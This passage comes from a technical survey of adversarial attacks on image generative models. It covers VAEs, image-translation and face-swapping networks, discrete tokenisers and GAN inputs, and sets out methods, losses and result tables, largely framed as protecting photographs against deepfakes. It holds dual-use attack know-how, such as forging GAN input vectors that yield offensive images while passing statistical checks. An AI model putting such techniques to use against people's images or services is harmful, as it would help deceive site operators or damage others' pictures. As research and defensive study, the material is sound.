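| Shifts the output in a direction given by a text, measured from the clean output | Zero | Yes |
| Pushes the output away from the input picture | The change made by the model | No, unless the model returns the picture unchanged |
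| Pulls the output or latent code towards a target | Distance from the target | No |
| Raises a diffusion model's denoising loss | The denoiser's error | No |
| Pushes the output away from an earlier output, with fresh noise in every run | Difference between two random draws | No |

Yeh and colleagues use objectives from both groups. Their Distorting Attack pushes the output away from G(x), so it must start away from the clean image. Their Nullifying Attack pulls the output towards the original photograph x, as if the network had done nothing. Its gradient is nonzero at the clean image, provided that the network would normally change the photograph. They start both attacks from random noise within the budget, although only the Distorting Attack requires it.

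An untargeted attack can also start at the clean image if it pushes the output away from the input x instead of from G(x). Ruiz and colleagues tried this on StarGAN, which saved one run of the generator because the attack didn't need G(x). With I-FGSM, it did only slightly less damage, with a mean ℓ2 error of 1.444 compared with 1.574 when they pushed the output away from G(x).

With G(x) as the reference, one FGSM step from the clean image should do nothing, but Ruiz and colleagues report a mean ℓ2 error of 0.335, about the same as the 0.319 they obtained with the input as the reference. They do not explain why the gradient was not zero. A small random start would be enough, and a rounding difference between two runs of the same network might be too, because a sign step turns even a gradient of one billionth into a full-sized move.

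Replacing the squared distance with a sum of absolute differences doesn't solve the problem, because that loss has a sharp corner at δ = 0, where software normally returns a gradient of zero. *Attack Deterministic Conditional Image Generative Models for Diverse and Controllable Generation* (Chu, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses such a loss and adds "micro" Gaussian noise before the first of ten steps. The attacker here is the model's user, whose model always fills a hole in a photograph in the same way. The purpose of the attack is to get several different versions, rather than to sabotage or protect anything. Sensitivity to the start is therefore an advantage, because changing the start can change how the hole is filled.

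An attack with a target can still need a non-zero start, as the text-guided version from Chu and colleagues shows. It uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and texts as points in a shared space. The attack computes the shift from the default output to the current output in that space, then maximises the cosine of the angle between this shift and the direction from one text description to another. At the clean image the shift is zero, so the angle is undefined and the formula divides zero by zero.

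### Denoising losses and fresh noise

An attack that raises a diffusion model's denoising loss can begin at the clean image. This loss is the squared difference between the noise added to an image's latent code and the noise the denoiser predicts. No denoiser predicts the noise perfectly, so the difference is not zero. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's weights to suit many images on average, but it does not place each image at a minimum with respect to its own pixels. If the attacker instead compared the denoiser's predictions for the clean and perturbed images, using the same added noise for both, the squared difference would have zero gradient at the clean image, and the attack could not begin there.

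Noise inside a model can also make the gradient at the clean image nonzero. If a VAE's encoder draws a new code each time it runs, two runs on the clean image give different codes, and e is the difference between them. The first gradient, 2Jᵀe, is then mostly random, so the model's noise takes the place of a random start. If the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of both codes, the random part averages out, and the gradient at the clean image points only towards inputs for which the encoder's variance is larger.

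This effect disappears if the attacker fixes the random seed so that both runs use the same noise, or uses the mean instead of a sample, as Kos and colleagues mostly did. Khan and Storkey's derivation also applies the same noise to the clean and perturbed inputs, so their loss still has its minimum at δ = 0. Two implementations of apparently the same attack can therefore behave differently when started at the clean image, depending on how they handle the seed.

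### Small starts and full-sized starts

The zero gradient justifies starting away from the clean image, but not spreading the start over the whole budget. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031. A uniform draw from that budget would have a standard deviation of about 0.018, 18 times that of the noise they started with. They chose this small start even though their ten steps of 0.007 were enough to cross the full range from −0.031 to +0.031.

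With sign steps, an attack escapes the clean image as easily from a tiny start as from a large one, because in the quadratic approximation the signs of the gradient depend only on the direction of δ. In the two-pixel example, a start at (0.00003, −0.00002) leads to the same poor corner as one a thousand times larger. Uniform starts from a tiny square also end at a poor corner one time in four, so restarts from tiny random starts can find different maxima. They also need fewer steps than wide starts can. In this example, five steps of 0.01 from a tiny start reach the edge of the budget (to within the size of the start), while a wide uniform start can need up to eight.

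A start can still be too small in practice. The gradient shrinks in proportion to δ, so an attack that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign moves very slowly at first. Rounding can also erase a small start. Many image models compute with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, so adding 0.000001 to a pixel value in that range changes nothing.

A full-sized random start has an advantage over a tiny one only if the quadratic approximation fails within the budget. The loss may then have high maxima that the attack cannot reach from near the clean image, and a wide start has some chance of landing close to one. A fair test of whether a particular generative model has such maxima would be to run the same attack from tiny noise and from uniform noise. Comparing I-FGSM with PGD cannot settle the question for an objective with e = 0, because I-FGSM may do badly just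 because it never leaves the clean image.

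## Attacks on variational autoencoders

Early attacks on VAEs used penalised optimisation rather than PGD. The attacker added a penalty on perturbation size to the loss, instead of fixing a budget, and minimised the sum with a general-purpose optimiser. These attacks also used a target image, so the gradient at the clean image was not zero.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder reconstruct a picture t from an input that still looked like the original x. Minimising the distance between the output and t only blurred the reconstruction. They therefore turned to the latent code and minimised

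Δ(E(x + δ), E(t)) + C‖δ‖,

where E is the encoder, Δ measures how far apart two codes are, and C sets the price of a larger perturbation. Pixel values had to stay valid, but nothing else limited δ. Tabacof and colleagues had considered a hard limit too small for people to notice, as in attacks on classifiers, but found that the reconstructions then looked too unlike the target. They ran each attack with 100 values of C instead and examined the whole range of results.

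They ran the attack on 25 random pairs of pictures, on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. Beyond that, each gain in similarity to the target took a roughly proportional increase in the perturbation, until the codes of the attacked picture and the target matched and the similarity levelled off. They had hoped for a sudden change, as in classifiers, where the probability of the wrong label jumps at some point. But the classifiers' logits, the raw scores that the last layer turns into probabilities, also changed in proportion to the perturbation. The jump comes from converting logits to probabilities, a step that autoencoders don't have.

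### Three losses for the same attack

At about the same time, Kos and colleagues also penalised the perturbation, minimising λ‖δ‖₂ + 𝓛(x + δ). They mostly attacked a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a discriminator to produce sharper images. On MNIST they ran Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel, for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. FGSM was much less effective. In one untargeted test on 100 digits, it changed the digit in none of the VAE's reconstructions and only two of the VAE-GAN's.

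They compared three choices of 𝓛. With D for the decoder, these are:

- **Classifier attack:** 𝓛 = −log p(intended digit | E(x + δ)). The attacker freezes the VAE-GAN, trains a small classifier on its latent codes, and then attacks the classifier.
- **VAE-loss attack:** 𝓛 = KL(code of x + δ ‖ standard normal) + H(D(E(t)), D(E(x + δ))). This is the VAE's own training loss, except that the reconstruction now has to match the target's reconstruction instead of the input. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and H, the cross-entropy, measures the mismatch between two pictures.
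- **Latent attack:** 𝓛 = ‖E(t) − E(x + δ)‖₂. The target code can come from a single picture or be the average code of many pictures of the same digit.

Averaging the results of Kos and colleagues over all 90 combinations of original and intended digit gives these success rates, which rest on classifying the re-encoded reconstructions:

| Attack | Success on MNIST | Success on SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images (MNIST, SVHN) |
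|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 22% | No effective setting found | 277, 274 |
| VAE loss | 76% | 3% | 734, 895 |
| Latent code | 78% | 51% | 236, 242 |

The classifier attack did badly even though the classifier was 98% accurate on clean digits. The classifier sometimes confidently labels a code far from that of any real picture, and the decoder then turns that code into an unrecognisable image.

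The tie on MNIST comes from attacks that targeted an average digit. Kos and colleagues also targeted single MNIST images, but their tables for the latent and VAE-loss attacks match to the last decimal place in all 90 combinations. They call this expected because both attacks used the same targets, but two different losses would be unlikely to produce identical results.

On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros by eye, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. Both attacks used λ = 10, but the same λ penalises the perturbation more or less heavily depending on the scale of the other loss, and the latent attack changed the pictures more (a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.80, against 2.36). That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in success. A bigger problem is that some of the perturbed house numbers no longer looked like the originals.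 Of twelve examples with zero as the target, two already looked like zeros before the model reconstructed them, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

The success rate on SVHN also varied with the target digit, from 90% or more for a five to 14% or less for an eight. Each target code came from one randomly chosen picture, so it is unclear whether eights in general are hard to imitate or only the chosen one was.

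CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, has no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues judged the attacks on it by eye. Most reconstructions from the latent attack resembled the target face. The VAE-loss attack did even better, with slightly smaller perturbations (8.98 against 9.78). Their summary that the latent attack consistently gave the best results is therefore too strong.

They also tried an untargeted latent attack, which pushed the latent code away from that of the clean picture. It normally failed because the distance between the codes can keep growing, so the optimiser gained more by changing the picture further than it lost through the penalty. PGD prevents this by setting a hard limit on the change to the picture, which is one reason to prefer it for untargeted attacks.

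### When matching latent codes works best

The decoder receives only the latent code, so a perturbed image with the same code as the target produces the same reconstruction. For a handwritten digit, the attacker has to match 50 numbers instead of 784, and the gradient passes only through the encoder, which explains why the latent attack took about a third of the time.

Pixel distance can also be a poor measure of what a picture shows. An even blend of a four and a zero is half as far from the zero as the four was, but it is neither digit. This may be why Tabacof and colleagues got only blur when they attacked the output. Kos and colleagues had more success on MNIST with what seems to be a similar attack, and they note that the earlier paper does not describe its exact setting.

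Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared the two approaches more systematically. For each pair of pictures, they ran the attack with 51 values of C and plotted the distance from the reconstruction to the target against the size of the perturbation. They expressed the perturbation as a share of the distance between the original and the target, and scaled the reconstruction's distance so that 1 is the reconstruction of the clean original and 0 is the model's best reconstruction of the target. They then measured the area under the curve, multiplied here by 100. An attack that reaches the target with a tiny perturbation scores close to 0, one that achieves nothing scores close to 100, and a straight line from corner to corner scores 50.

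The attack used the L-BFGS-B optimiser, which estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients and keeps each pixel within its limits. It started from a random perturbation. The paper gives the perturbation's range as 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸, which is probably a misprint, since almost any draw from that range would turn the whole picture white.

They attacked two ordinary VAEs and DRAW, which builds an image over several steps and can use attention to work on a small window at a time. Each cell below gives the area for the latent attack, then for the output attack. A smaller area means a stronger attack.

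| Model | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 / 35 | 19 / 19 | 31 / 27 | 25 / 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 / 56 | 18 / 19 | 28 / 24 | 27 / 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 27 / 38 | 9 / 13 | 21 / 31 | 19 / 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 35 / 48 | 27 / 27 | 36 / 35 | 33 / 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 / 29 | 74 / 21 | 81 / 29 | 75 / 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 91 / 69 | 96 / 34 | 97 / 40 | 95 / 47 |
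| All models | 47 / 46 | 41 / 22 | 49 / 31 | 46 / 33 |

The latent attack has a better average than the output attack on the first four models, but for the two ordinary VAEs nearly all of its advantage comes from MNIST. On faces, the output attack did better on both of these VAEs, which agrees with what Kos and colleagues saw on CelebA.

With 16 steps, the latent attack almost stops working, and the output attack is much stronger. This may be because DRAW samples a new code at every step, and each code depends on the picture so far, so the attacker has to match a whole sequence of codes that affect one another. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the bottleneck argument that matching codes is attractive mainly when a model squeezes the picture through one small code.

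In the examples that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues inspected, even the better attacks in this comparison never made the model reconstruct the target well without visibly changing the input.

### Comparing codes as distributions

The ℓ2 distance between the means of two latent codes ignores their variances, which is why Tabacof and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for VAEs. For two distributions p and q it is

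KL[p ‖ q] = ∫ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)) dz.

The order matters. If p and q are normal distributions with the same mean, but p has a standard deviation of 0.1 and q of 1, then KL[p ‖ q] is about 1.8 and KL[q ‖ p] about 47. Kuzina and colleagues use a symmetric version, the average of the two:

SKL[p, q] = ½ KL[p ‖ q] + ½ KL[q ‖ p].

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, this simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ². Moving a mean by 0.5 gives a value of 12.5 if σ is 0.1 but only 0.125 if σ is 1, so the attack concentrates on the numbers that the encoder specifies precisely. This is sensible because numbers that carry little information about the picture usually stay close to the standard normal, with σ near 1.

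Kuzina and colleagues' targeted attack, which they call "supervised", minimises the SKL between the code distributions of the perturbed picture and the target, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, a hard limit like the one in PGD. If the norm is ℓ2, as seems likely, the root-mean-square change in a picture of 784 values is at most 0.036, about a third of what Kos and colleagues' latent attack used on MNIST. Kuzina and colleagues attacked 50 pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with 10 targets each, and the reconstructions were closer to the targets than to the originals. This remained true when they trained the VAE with a heavier penalty on its codes, which is supposed to make it more robust.

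The untargeted attack of Kuzina and colleagues maximises ‖Jδ‖², where J is the encoder's Jacobian at the clean picture. J does not depend on δ, so the attacker needs to compute it only once per picture. For an ℓ2 limit, the solution is the top eigenvector that Khan and Storkey later used. The drawback is that the attack relies on the linear approximation throughout, whereas PGD computes a new gradient at every step. Kuzina and colleagues made six perturbations per picture because different starting points gave different perturbations.

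### Attacking the top of a hierarchy

NVAE is a much larger VAE with a stack of latent codes. Its encoder draws the top code from the picture alone, and each lower code from the picture and all the codes above it. Kuzina and colleagues attacked a version trained on CelebA, using 15 faces with three targets each, and included only the top one, two, four or eight levels in the SKL. They measured the results with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares two pictures at several scales.

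| Top levels attacked | Clean and perturbed input | Their reconstructions | Reconstructions of the target and the perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

When the loss included only the top level, the perturbed face was almost identical to the original (0.99), but its reconstruction was very different (0.25). The reconstruction took on broad features of the target, such as the direction of the face, the hairstyle and the smile. It resembled the target most when the loss included two levels, and with eight it was closer to the original than to the target.

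Kuzina and colleagues assume that the lower levels hold details that are of little use to the attacker. A change at the top also affects the lower codes, because each depends on the codes above it. The lower levels still receive the perturbed picture, which looks like the original, so they could in principle repair the damage, but the score of 0.25 shows that they mostly didn't. Adding more levels gives the attacker more details to match with the same small perturbation, which would explain the weaker result with eight levels. Kuzina and colleagues do not report an attack on the lower levels alone, which would test their assumption directly.

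### Encoders in current systems

Few people now generate pictures with a small VAE, but latent diffusion models still pass every picture a user edits through a VAE encoder. *CAT* (2025) attributes the success of protective perturbations to the distorted latent codes that this encoder produces for protected pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis and retrains only Stable Diffusion's encoder to withstand perturbations, including those from Glaze.

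An encoder may also look more robust than it is because the attack is weak. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, blame layers that almost flatten some directions. If a layer shrinks a direction to a thousandth of its length, backpropagation shrinks the gradient along that direction just as much, and several such layers can leave almost nothing. Their remedy is to maximise a product,

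L = Δ_out · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁),

where Δ_out is the change in the output and the other terms are the changes after each earlier layer. By the product rule, the gradient of L contains Δ_out times the gradients from all those layers, so the attack can continue even if the gradient of Δ_out has vanished. Every factor is zero at the clean image, and the attack accordingly starts from random noise much smaller than the budget. It then takes Adam steps and clips the perturbation to an ℓ∞ limit after each one, so it is a form of projected gradient ascent without the sign.

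Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would damage many images. On two of the five autoencoders they tested, their attack only matched the best existing one. It did 14 to 16% more damage on DiffAE, which has a diffusion model as its decoder, and the paper reports a gain of 38 to 57% on NVAE. But the rival attack on NVAE attacked all the latent levels at once. Results from Kuzina and colleagues suggest this is a poor choice, at least for targeted attacks, so some of the gain may be due to a weak baseline.

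Other recent image models use discrete tokenisers. The encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, and the model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. This replacement has no useful gradient, because a small change in a vector usually leaves the nearest entry the same. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) therefore maximises the squared distance between the vectors of the attacked and clean pictures before replacement. It uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with ℓ∞ budgets.

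Perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255 badly distorted reconstructions from the tokeniser TiTok, while reconstructions from the tokeniser FlexTok still showed recognisable subjects. Both were about equally easy to attack when Bhagwatkar and colleagues used them for classification, so vulnerability in one task does not predict vulnerability in the other. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of an attack's effect, because even attacks that failed to change a classifier's answer altered about 125 of TiTok's 128 tokens.

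These budgets are far smaller than the perturbations in the early work. A limit of 4/255 is about 0.016 per value, less than a sixth of the root-mean-square change that Kos and colleagues needed on MNIST. Tabacof and colleagues' conclusion that autoencoders are hard to attack does not seem to hold for these models. The images are much larger here, which gives the attacker many more values to change.

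Matching a target image also still works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues perturbed a photograph of fruit by at most 4/255 so that its vectors resembled those of a photograph of a Samoyed dog, and a language model that used the tokeniser UniTok then described a Samoyed. The attacker needed no access to the language model. This kind of attack also moved UniTok's reconstruction closer to the target image. An attack on a classifier's label changed the label but left the reconstruction close to the original, as Kos and colleagues also found with their classifier attack.

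## Attacks on image-translation networks and face manipulation

An image-translation network is meant to change its input, unlike a VAE, which should reproduce it, so an attacker can make the network fail by causing it to return the photograph unchanged or too damaged to use. Yeh and colleagues tried both in 2020, in response to DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into realistic fake nudes with one click. The app soon went offline, but its source code was already public. The attacker here is someone protecting their own photograph, and the model user is someone who runs a network like DeepNude's on it.

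### Undoing the edit or ruining it

The attacker maximises one of two losses:

- Nullifying Attack: −‖G(x + δ) − x‖²
- Distorting Attack: ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖²

Yeh and colleagues ran PGD from a random start for 100 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. Together, the steps could cross the allowed range two and a half times. The budget is very large, letting each pixel value change by up to 51 of 255 levels, so the perturbation was probably visible in many photographs.

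The attacks targeted six networks that edit faces. Four were CycleGANs, which learn from two unmatched collections of pictures. One turned smiles into frowns, one made black hair blond, one removed hair and one added glasses. The other two networks, a pix2pix and a pix2pixHD, learn from matched pairs of pictures. They changed hair colour in two stages, first covering the hair with a white mask and then filling the mask with blond hair.

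Attacks on classifiers usually raise the model's own training loss. The nearest equivalent for a GAN is to lower the discriminator's score for the output. Yeh and colleagues tried this with the loss −D(G(x + δ)), but the results were poor. They explain that the generator and discriminator improve together, so after training the discriminator's gradient points only towards the subtle differences that still separate a good fake from a real photograph. They then trained another discriminator to tell unedited photographs from edited ones. In their example, attacking with it preserved the smile but covered the output with oily, iridescent spots, because this discriminator had learned to respond to the smile and not to image quality.

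The two distance-based losses worked much better. Yeh and colleagues compared them using a distortion score,

log ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖² / log ‖δ‖² − 1,

with negative values set to zero. The Distorting Attack scored between 0.14 and 0.20 on the six networks, and no other loss exceeded 0.14 on any of them. The Nullifying Attack came first on a corresponding similarity score, though it reached only 0.02 on the smile network and 0.08 on the glasses network. Those edits change a small part of the face, so there may have been little to undo. The sizes of these scores mean little, because a ratio of logarithms depends on the units. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would change them.

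They also report that the squared distance stopped pix2pix from changing the hair colour, while the plain ℓ2 distance was too weak. This is puzzling because the gradients of these two losses differ only by a positive factor, so a sign step should move every pixel the same way with either one.

The Nullifying Attack suits an owner who wants the true picture to stay in circulation, while the Distorting Attack suits one who wants it to be obvious that somebody used an editing network. When Yeh and colleagues summed the losses for the four CycleGANs to find a single perturbation, the Nullifying Attack still worked on all four, but the Distorting Attack did less damage than it had on each network separately. They suggest that the distortions differ in direction and partly cancel, whereas the Nullifying Attack has the same target for every network. A model user could also run the network again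 on the nullified output. In their example, four consecutive passes still produced no frown, although small flaws built up.

### Four architectures and one threshold

At about the same time, Ruiz and colleagues covered both aims with a single objective by changing the reference r. They counted an output as disrupted if its ℓ2 error relative to the clean output was at least 0.05. The table gives their results for FGSM and for I-FGSM with 20 steps of 0.01, using ε = 0.05 unless noted. PGD did about as well as I-FGSM.

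| Network | Edit | Disrupted by FGSM | Disrupted by I-FGSM | Mean error, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Hair colour, gender, age | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD | Label map to street scene | 96% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN | Photograph to Monet | 22% | 100% | 0.802 |
| CycleGAN | Zebra to horse | 21% | 100% | 0.242 |
| GANimation | Facial expression | 0% | 34.9% | 0.046 |
| GANimation, ε = 0.1 | Facial expression | 1.5% | 93.9% | 0.098 |

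GANimation looks much more robust than the others, but some of the difference may come from the measurement. The network outputs new colours and an attention mask that marks which parts of the photograph to replace. If the mask covers only the mouth, the damage stays around there, and averaging the error over the whole picture dilutes it. Ruiz and colleagues illustrated the 0.05 threshold with damaged StarGAN outputs, where the error can spread over the whole face, so a GANimation smile could look clearly wrong and still count as a failed attack.

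I-FGSM attacks that pulled StarGAN's output towards a black, white or random image gave errors of 0.335 to 0.694, less than half the error from pushing the output away from the clean one.

Ruiz and colleagues also adapted the latent attack of Kos and colleagues to StarGAN, applying it separately to each of the network's 11 intermediate layers. With 10 PGD steps, the error ranged from 0.218 at the first layer to 0.817 at the last, with layer 4 second best at 0.656. Attacking the output directly gave 1.365. Kos and colleagues found the opposite on house numbers, where matching latent codes worked far better than matching reconstructions. But the two latent attacks have different aims. Matching a target's code determines what the decoder outputs, whereas pushing a layer's values away from normal, as Ruiz and colleagues seem to have done, need not change the output much, because later layers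 may hardly respond. The comparison also favours the output attack, which directly maximises the error used to judge it.

### When the attacker does not know the edit

An owner who posts a photograph does not know which class c a user of StarGAN or GANimation will pick, and a perturbation tuned to a smile may fail if the request is for closed eyes. The owner therefore wants a large total over all the classes,

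Σ L(G(x + δ, c), r).

Ruiz and colleagues tested two ways to find a single perturbation that works across classes. The joint attack sums the loss over all classes at every step, which takes one gradient per class. The iterative attack uses one class at each step and cycles through them, so it takes no more computation than an attack on a single class.

They tested both on GANimation with ε = 0.05 and 80 steps. The last column gives the ℓ2 difference that remained between input and output in a separate test, where the attacker tried to make the network return its input. Without an attack, this difference was 0.0215.

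| Class used in the attack | Outputs disrupted | Mean error | Change left when undoing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 45.7% | 0.053 | 0.000309 |
| All classes in turn | 75.6% | 0.075 | 0.000080 |
| All classes summed | 53.8% | 0.062 | 0.000017 |
| Correct class | 68.7% | 0.071 | 0.000047 |

Cycling through the classes did more damage than using the correct class throughout. The correct-class attack therefore had not found the best perturbation, since it maximised the same error that the test measured, within the same budget. Changing the class at every step may have helped the search leave poor local maxima, though Ruiz and colleagues do not test this. More steps also seem to help, because PGD with the correct class had disrupted only 30.4% of outputs after 20 steps. All four mean errors are close to the threshold of 0.05, so small differences in error produce large differences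 in the success rate.

The class hardly mattered for nullifying the edit, and even a perturbation made for the wrong class removed over 98% of the change. As with the four CycleGANs, the target is the original photograph for every class. GANimation's attention mask may also make nullifying easier, because a mask that marks nothing for replacement leaves the photograph unchanged whatever the model user requests. Nullifying looks like the safer choice for an owner worried about this particular network.

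### Perturbations that survive training

Face-swapping programs of the same period needed training for each pair of people. The user trained one encoder on faces of two people, A and B, with a separate decoder for each. To put B's face into a video of A, the program encoded A's face in every frame and decoded it with B's decoder. Someone forging a politician's speech would probably train the model on that politician's videos, including any protected ones, and the model could then learn to reconstruct perturbed faces correctly.

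Segalis and Galili (2020), in *OGAN*, looked for perturbations that work whether or not the model has trained on them. Their method assigns each frame a small random rotation and shift. A separate network learns to perturb the frame, by at most 2/255 per value, so that A's own autoencoder outputs the face with that rotation and shift. Because these differ between frames, the face in the swapped video jumps around. For each batch, Segalis and Galili updated the perturbing network eight times, then trained the face swapper on the perturbed frames.

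The table compares OGAN with the Distorting Attack, which was run for 1,000 PGD steps with the same budget. The score is the relative increase in colour differences between consecutive frames of the swapped video, so 0.06 means 6% more flicker than in a swap of the unprotected video. Each cell gives the Distorting Attack's score first and OGAN's second.

| Face-swapping model | Protected frames left out of training | Protected frames included |
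|---|---|---|
| DFL-H128, A to B | 0.270 / 0.184 | 0.019 / 0.061 |
| DFL-H128, A to a third person, C | 0.078 / 0.058 | 0.006 / 0.018 |
| DFL-SAE, A to B | 0.232 / 0.169 | 0.059 / 0.075 |
| RealFace, A to B | 0.359 / 0.280 | 0.159 / 0.149 |

Both attacks computed their perturbations on DFL-H128 with faces A and B, so the other rows test transfer. Training on the protected frames weakened both attacks in every row. In the first row, it removed 93% of the Distorting Attack's effect and about two thirds of OGAN's. Some effect remained even after 500,000 training iterations (0.021 and 0.054), and Segalis and Galili describe the artefacts as still highly noticeable. An owner who expects the model user to train on other material would do better with the Distorting Attack. However, the evidence is thin because all the protected frames came from one video of one person and each score seems to come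 from a single trained model, so the small gap on RealFace may be chance.

### Attacks that only query the model

A black-box attacker has to do without backpropagation. *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) adapts several query attacks from classifiers. One of them, NES, estimates the gradient from n random directions uᵢ, drawn in opposite pairs:

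∇L ≈ (1/σn) Σ uᵢ L(G(x + σuᵢ), r),

where σ sets the distance of each probe from the current picture. Another, SimBA, changes one pixel value at a time and keeps the changes that help.

The paper's own method, Leaking Transferable Perturbations (LTP), reuses information from earlier attacks. It first runs NES on a small set of pictures and applies principal component analysis to the resulting perturbations to find the directions in which they vary most. For each new picture, it tries adding or subtracting these directions, as SimBA does with pixels, and switches to single pixels when progress stalls.

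LTP undid GANimation's edits with an average of 231 queries per picture, compared with 531 for the next best method, and half of the pictures needed fewer than 20. It ruined StarGAN's outputs with 136 queries, compared with 444 for SimBA. Its success rate was 98.8% on GANimation and 100% on StarGAN. These results suggest that each network has weaknesses that recur from picture to picture, so perturbations for different faces have much in common.

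LTP's first phase took about 105,000 queries for GANimation and 46,000 for StarGAN. If the reported averages leave these out, spreading them over the test pictures brings the totals to about 266 and 182 per picture, still the lowest in the comparison. But someone with a single photograph to protect would need far fewer queries with NES or SimBA, so LTP makes more sense for a service that protects thousands of pictures. LTP's speed also came with somewhat weaker disruption in an earlier version, *Efficient Disruptions of Black-Box Image Translation Deepfake Generation Systems* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2021). On StarGAN, LTP moved the outputs less far from normal than SimBA did, scoring 45.0 against SimBA's 50.4 on FID, a measure of the difference between two sets of images.

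Ruiz and colleagues criticise two rival black-box approaches. The first needs tens of thousands of queries per picture, which a website could easily notice and block. The second trains a surrogate network, which requires a large collection of suitable training pictures and a rough guess at what kind of network and edit the model user will choose.

### Attacking a GAN's random input

A basic GAN takes a random vector z as input instead of a picture, but *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) showed that an attacker who controls z can still misuse the generator. In the paper's scenario, a website lets visitors make pictures with a GAN and saves or shares the results. The attacker uses a copy of the generator to find a z that produces an offensive picture, which then appears on the site.

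The search minimises

d(t, G(z)) + Σ ωᵢ (mᵢ − m̂ᵢ(z))²,

where t is the picture the attacker wants and d is a distance such as the mean squared error. The second term takes the place of the budget. It compares the moments of the numbers in z (their mean, mean square and so on), written m̂ᵢ(z), with the values mᵢ that a genuine random vector should have, so that the forged vector looks ordinary. The search starts from a random draw of z and uses Adam. When genuine vectors come from a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], it also clips every number to that range, much as PGD does with pixels.

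Pasquini and colleagues tried to reproduce 128 pictures from collections unrelated to the generators' training data, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. With a generator trained on CIFAR10, the mean squared error was 0.0106 for input vectors of 100 numbers and 0.0037 for vectors of 512, which give the attacker more values to adjust. A generator trained on coloured handwritten digits failed to reproduce the targets, probably because its training pictures were too uniform. Conditional GANs gave larger errors, but the attack succeeded for every class the website's owner might set.

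Nearly all the forged vectors passed a statistical test for genuine ones. The test should reject 5% of genuine vectors, about 6 in 128, so the forged ones passed slightly too often. A site that received many of them might notice this, but it could not tell from a single vector. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that checking the output picture would be a more direct defence. They also found a family of GANs with a different architecture that resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR10.

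### Current face-swapping systems

Face swappers no longer need training for each pair of people. In *ID-Eraser*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design, in which an identity encoder reduces one photograph of the source, the person whose face the model user wants, to a short vector. The generator inserts that identity into a target picture, which supplies the pose, expression and background. Perturbing the target picture protects only that picture, because the model user can put the victim's face into any other. The victim therefore has to protect the source photograph.

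An attacker with full access to a face swapper can use small pixel perturbations to make the swapped face resemble the source person less. Luo and colleagues' claim that such perturbations can't do this, because modern identity encoders barely react to them, is therefore too strong. In *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) perturbed source photographs with ε = 0.05 and 150 steps against the face swapper SimSwap. The similarity between the swapped face and the source person, measured by a face-recognition network, fell from 0.534 to 0.192, but blurring the perturbed photograph before the swap brought it back to 0.521. As written, their untargeted PGD starts at the clean photograph, where its gradient is zero, so the implementation presumably adds a small random start.

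ID-Eraser changes the identity vector computed by ArcFace, a face-recognition network, and a trained generator redraws the photograph to match the changed vector while keeping it close to the original in appearance. It uses no pixel budget and no gradient steps for each picture. Luo and colleagues report that the similarity score from a commercial Tencent service fell from 0.76 to 0.36. They say that the method needs no surrogate model, but ArcFace plays much the same role during training, and some face swappers also use ArcFace. In *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, Huang, Zhou and Shu (2025) also train a network to produce the perturbation, which they place in the coarse, slowly varying parts of the picture.

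Newer face swappers often use diffusion models, but *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption* (2026) notes that these also take identity vectors from ArcFace, which gives attackers a familiar target. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026) reports that perturbations made against one diffusion-based swapper, FaceAdapter, also worked on REFace and DiffFace but had limited effect on DiffSwap, whose swaps were poor even without an attack. The paper's test of blurring and compression used a budget of 75/255. If that limit applies to pixel values, it is nearly six times the budget that Yao and colleagues used and exceeds even the one in the 2020 attacks on CycleGAN. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) notes that methods across the field often make perturbations more visible to gain protection, or weaken protection to make them less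 visible.

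## Attacks on diffusion models during image editing

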